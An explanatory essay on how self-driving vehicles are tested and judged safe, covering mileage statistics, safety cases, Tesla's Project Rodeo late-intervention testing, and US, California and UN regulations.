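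### Why test miles alone can't prove that a car is safe

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is:

*P = e^(−λn)*

The highest rate still compatible with such a record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes *P* equal to 5%:

*λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n*

By the statistical rule of three, a fleet that has driven 3 million miles without a death could still have a true rate as high as one death per million miles.

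In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock did an equivalent calculation for American roads, where there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its own death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. The death rate changes from year to year, but the fleet would still have to drive 300 million miles if the rate were 1.0, or 214 million if it were 1.4.

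The same formula gives much lower figures for less serious events. The last row assumes, for illustration, that one in six of the people killed is a pedestrian:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Pedestrian death | 0.18 | 1.65 billion |

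These figures are best cases. A single death raises the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years.

Injury comparisons based on the few million miles a developer can drive before release reflect both the software and the safety driver, who is in the car for most of those miles and prevents some crashes. Waymo's 170 million driverless miles come from many versions of its software, and a single update can introduce a new fault. One update did so with stopped school buses, and even the fix may not have worked. If an update changes how the car predicts pedestrians' paths, the miles driven before it become weaker evidence.

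In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, a researcher argues that the RAND approach is unrealistic because it ignores everything known about a car except its accident-free miles. Nobody would put a car on the road without some earlier reason to trust it, so the useful question is how much accident-free driving adds to that trust.

A simple example shows the effect. Suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate, and it then drives 100 million miles without a death. The result depends heavily on how confident the engineers were beforehand:

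| Probability that the car is the safer kind, before driving | After 100 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 99% |

Track tests and simulation can reduce the miles a developer needs, provided they justify the starting figure. The researcher concedes that strong safety claims are still hard to prove.

### From simulation to an empty driver's seat

Developers usually move from simulation to a closed track, then to public roads with a safety driver, and only then remove the driver. New software normally goes back to simulation first. Consumer Reports found that many companies relied more on simulation and closed tracks after the Tempe crash, and monitored their safety drivers more closely.

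Some developers return to the test track before removing the human driver. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) describes how the truck developer ran its trucks with nobody on board at a Phoenix test track in October 2025, after months of supervised driving on public roads. To replace what the human did, Waabi first added backup power, computing, steering and braking, along with software that monitors the truck for faults and chooses a safe response. Remote staff can give the truck a new route, but Waabi doesn't rely on them for anything urgent because the connection might fail.

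Companies vary widely in how long they spend at each stage. According to Electrek, Waymo tested in Austin for six months with safety drivers and another six without them before it opened its taxi service. Tesla tested there with safety drivers for a few months and announced its first driverless tests only weeks before its planned launch. The comparison reflects poorly on Tesla, but months are a crude measure because they don't show how many miles each company drove or what its cars did wrong.

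The stage with a safety driver has a peculiar risk. People watch the road closely when they expect the car to make a mistake in the next few minutes, and much less closely when it has driven well for weeks. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of its findings updated in April 2026, calls this automation complacency. With invented but plausible numbers, it can make better software more dangerous to test:

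| Dangerous errors by the software | Share that the safety driver misses | Errors that nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 miles | 1 in 10,000 | One every 100,000 miles |
| One every 1,000 miles | 1 in 50 | One every 50,000 miles |
| One every million miles | 1 in 2 | One every 2 million miles |

Between the first row and the second, the software becomes 100 times better, but the number of uncorrected errors doubles. Developers should therefore supervise their safety drivers more strictly as the software improves, at least until the software is about as good as in the third row.

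### What a safety case adds

After a car completes the testing stages, engineers still have to show that it is safe enough. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its main claim might be that a taxi in a certain city will injure fewer pedestrians than careful human drivers do. Engineers divide that claim into smaller ones, for example that the taxi slows down beside parked vehicles, that its detector finds a half-hidden child in time, and that its brakes respond as quickly as they do in the simulator. They support each smaller claim with evidence, such as miss rates on recorded images or results from tests with dummies.

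A safety case makes gaps in the evidence easier to find. If the recordings behind the claim about children contain only 71 children at night, as in the study by Li and colleagues, a reviewer can point to that part of the argument and ask for more data. The company must also write down its assumptions. In a safety case for its Tempe tests, Uber would have had to claim that the safety driver would watch the road, and its own camera recordings could have disproved that.

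The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to launch the system, and they can list only the hazards they have thought of. An outside reviewer with access to the raw results is a useful check on both the conflict of interest and the missed hazards. A reviewer who receives only a summary can do little more than judge whether the argument is coherent.

### How published release criteria differ

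Developers measure their systems against different standards. Waymo's collision test uses a model of an attentive driver, while Zoox compares its estimate of total harm with its own targets. Waabi reports only that it did a safety assessment before its driverless track runs.

Waymo's comparison starts once an emergency has begun, so it doesn't measure how often the car gets into one. Suppose new software hits 10% fewer pedestrians than the model driver in each emergency, but drives closer to parked cars and so gets into twice as many emergencies. It would pass the test even though it would hit 80% more pedestrians per mile. Waymo's other criteria may catch this.

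Zoox's approach should include such a change, because its estimate covers all injuries. But the estimate is only as accurate as Zoox's figures for how often pedestrians step out in front of its taxis. The total can also hide a rise in pedestrian injuries if injuries from rear-end collisions fall, unless the company sets a separate target for pedestrians. Using both kinds of criterion is safer than relying on either alone.

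Waabi explains much less about its methods than Waymo and Zoox do, as one would expect from a company announcement about a milestone. It calls the assessment "rigorous" but gives no threshold that could have stopped the runs.

### Project Rodeo

Safety drivers also have to decide when to take over. In 2024 Business Insider interviewed nine current and former Tesla test drivers and three engineers about a programme called Project Rodeo. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) and Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver* summarise the interviews.

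Tesla's Project Rodeo had several teams. The "golden manual" team followed traffic rules and used no driver assistance. Drivers on the "critical intervention" team were told to let the Full Self-Driving software continue after a mistake and to take over only to prevent a crash, according to three members of the team and five drivers familiar with it. According to the drivers and internal documents, cars rolled through red lights, swerved into other lanes and broke speed limits on public roads while the software was in control.

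Drivers told the reporters that supervisors criticised them for taking over too soon, and that they feared losing their jobs. John Bernal, one of the few who gave their names, said that nobody told him to break the law deliberately but that it was strongly implied. His trainers taught him to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking.

Some drives were meant to teach the software about pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. On one, a former tester let the car come within about three feet (0.9 metres) of a cyclist, who jumped off his bike in terror. The tester's trainer called the late reaction "perfect". None of the people interviewed had been in a crash while testing.

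Waymo reportedly has a team that does similar work, according to Electrek, but with dummies at closed sites.

### The case for intervening late

A former Tesla engineer explained that if drivers keep taking over too early, "we don't really get to the exact moment" when the cause becomes clear. When a driver brakes 30 metres from a pedestrian, engineers can't tell from the recording whether the software had missed the pedestrian or was about to brake. Suppose drivers take over 100 times near pedestrians, and the software would have stopped the car in 90 of those cases. Engineers would have 100 apparent failures and no easy way to find the ten real ones. If they trained the software to copy the early braking, it might start braking for people only waiting at the kerb.

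Resimulation can't fully replace the seconds of driving lost when a person takes over, because the simulated car leaves the recorded route after that point. Tests with dummies can't either, because dummies don't behave like real pedestrians. If the extra data from late intervention help a company fix a dangerous fault months earlier in a large fleet, intervening late could prevent more injuries than it causes. Another former Tesla engineer compared the software to a child who never learns to ride a bicycle if a parent holds on the entire time.

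### The case against it

Project Rodeo put people at risk, including a cyclist who had not agreed to take part and didn't know that a test was under way.

The margin for error is also very small. In the earlier track example, the car is travelling at 25 mph and the safety driver needs half a second to react. The car can stop in time if the driver decides to brake when it is 14.5 metres from the pedestrian. If the driver decides at 12 metres, only 0.22 seconds later, the car hits the pedestrian at about 13 mph. No driver can judge distance and speed that precisely every time, and a driver who fears criticism for taking over too soon will tend to wait too long.

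Late intervention doesn't produce the complete recording the engineer wants, because a responsible driver still has to take over before a collision. On a track, the software can continue until the car stops or hits the dummy. A developer can also record what the software plans to do at each moment. If the planned path still runs through the pedestrian at the last moment the driver can safely wait, engineers have already learned most of what they need. The engineer's argument is therefore stronger for the early part of an encounter, when the car still has room, than for the last second, when the drivers say Tesla wanted them to wait.

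Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that regulations placed no "meaningful limits" on how companies developed the technology, and that companies had strong incentives to cut corners at the expense of other road users. He and Widen had earlier criticised Tesla for using untrained customers as test drivers, in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). The complaint about training applies less to the Project Rodeo drivers, who were experienced employees, but the concern about incentives is more relevant if supervisors really did reward near misses.

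Some critics object to road testing in general. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a blog post, quotes a critic who wrote a book on driving and argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused as many deaths and injuries. He admits that the legal parallel is loose. His argument also leaves out the harm that human drivers cause every day, which has to be weighed against the harm from testing. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, another blog post, accepts that testing puts the public at risk and compares it with letting teenagers learn to drive beside an adult. That is a reasonable defence of ordinary supervised testing, but not of Project Rodeo, where test drivers waited until the last moment to see whether the car would brake, a risk no sensible parent would take with a teenager.

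### What the drivers' testimony can establish

Most of the people interviewed were anonymous, so readers can't check their positions or motives, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. But several people from three states independently described the same instruction, one let the reporters use his name, and internal documents supported part of the account. This is good evidence that some Tesla supervisors encouraged late interventions on public roads during the period the drivers described.

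This evidence can't show how common the practice was, whether senior managers had approved it, or whether it continues. The fact that none of the nine drivers crashed is not very reassuring either. Even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 28% of such drivers having crashed. Tesla could answer most of these questions by publishing how far its cars were from a collision at each takeover, and how many takeovers came too late.

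### What federal law requires before road testing

American federal law does not require developers to show that their testing is safe before it starts. In December 2019, after the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an automated driving system on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to check whether each company's plan included adequate safeguards, such as monitoring the safety driver's attention. It asked Arizona to require developers to submit an application with a plan for managing the risks of testing, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit.

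NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary reports were the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more consensus.

The lack of consensus was a fair reason not to grade a detector's performance, but a poor reason not to collect the reports at all. Even without an agreed theory of ADS safety, NHTSA could have checked whether a company monitored its safety drivers. The NTSB notes that many of the voluntary reports lack meaningful safety information and that NHTSA does not evaluate them.

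The recommendations have had mixed results:

| Recipient | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require and evaluate safety self-assessments | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require a risk plan and an expert review | Open, awaiting response |
| Association of state motor vehicle administrators | Tell other states about the crash and encourage similar rules | Closed in December 2020 |
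| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

The closing dates come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The open items were unchanged in April 2026, more than six years after the letters. The NTSB can't force anyone to comply. Some states have since written their own requirements, but many others have none.

### California's rules

California has the most detailed rules on when self-driving vehicles may use public roads. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each testing phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The law firm Sidley's summary, *California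 Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adds that low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles in each phase.

The minimum test distances can reveal a vehicle that makes frequent mistakes, but they are too short to establish that it drives as safely as a person. By the rule of three, a light vehicle that completes all 100,000 miles without a crash could still have a true rate of one crash every 33,000 miles. Human drivers have one reported crash about every 526,000 miles. A truck that completes its million miles without a crash could still have a true rate of one every 333,000 miles.

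The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case, which California now requires with each permit application. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the safety case must cover at least 14 safety areas, and the DMV will evaluate its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Before commercial deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, though the rules don't define that phrase.

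Because the standard is undefined, the DMV can respond to hazards nobody has foreseen. But developers can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough, and two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same safety case. Publishing the reasons for each decision would gradually make the standard clearer.

The DMV can revoke a permit, limit a fleet's size, or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it may drive. A company also needs a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including a different level of automation or different days of operation. Each modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements.

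Before the 2026 revision, the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers* required test drivers to monitor the car actively and obey traffic law even while the software was driving, except where safety demanded otherwise. Letting a car roll through a red light to collect data would clearly break that rule. But a draft of the new rules from the California DMV (2026) excludes vehicles whose driver-assistance systems can't perform the whole driving task. Tesla describes its customer software as supervised driver assistance, so the rules for test drivers may not have covered Project Rodeo, even though a cyclist faces the same danger however the software is classified.

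### The United Nations regulation

Many countries outside the United States base their vehicle approvals on shared United Nations regulations. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes these regulations voted for the first one on fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation would require manufacturers to present a safety case and run a safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

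The draft United Nations rules on vehicle approval, numbered 185, were not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent them to the participating countries on 30 July, and they will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object. Once adopted, they will govern the approval of vehicles but won't replace national rules on testing prototypes.

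The forum also approved a parallel global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal that combines simulation, track tests and real-world driving with a safety case and monitoring after release. Requiring all three kinds of test makes sense because each can reveal errors in the others. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the two regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

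### The American plan for competency standards

NHTSA now intends to write federal standards for how well an automated driving system must drive. Sidley quotes the agency's plan to identify "behavioral competencies" and test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". NHTSA has not published a list of these competencies, but yielding to someone who crosses the road outside a crosswalk would be an obvious candidate.

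NHTSA is at an early stage of developing its first safety standards for self-driving cars. In 2026 Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the agency was preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before a rule is proposed. NHTSA expects to introduce the standards by January 2029, according to a brief item from the financial news service Newsquawk, *US NHTSA says it expects to introduce its first federal safety standards*. That date looks optimistic, because the agency has just proposed delaying its much simpler rule on automatic emergency braking by two years.

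In the meantime, NHTSA's other measures are voluntary or make deployment easier. Its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposes a voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing these vehicles. The agency's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) covers the exemptions companies need to deploy certain vehicles commercially, such as those without a steering wheel or pedals.

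Competency tests would set the same minimum standard in every state. A staged crossing would catch a car that never yields to pedestrians away from crosswalks, which federal law does not do today. But as with the dummy tests, a few successful runs can't show that failures are rare, so regulators would still need a safety case before release and reliable incident reports afterward.
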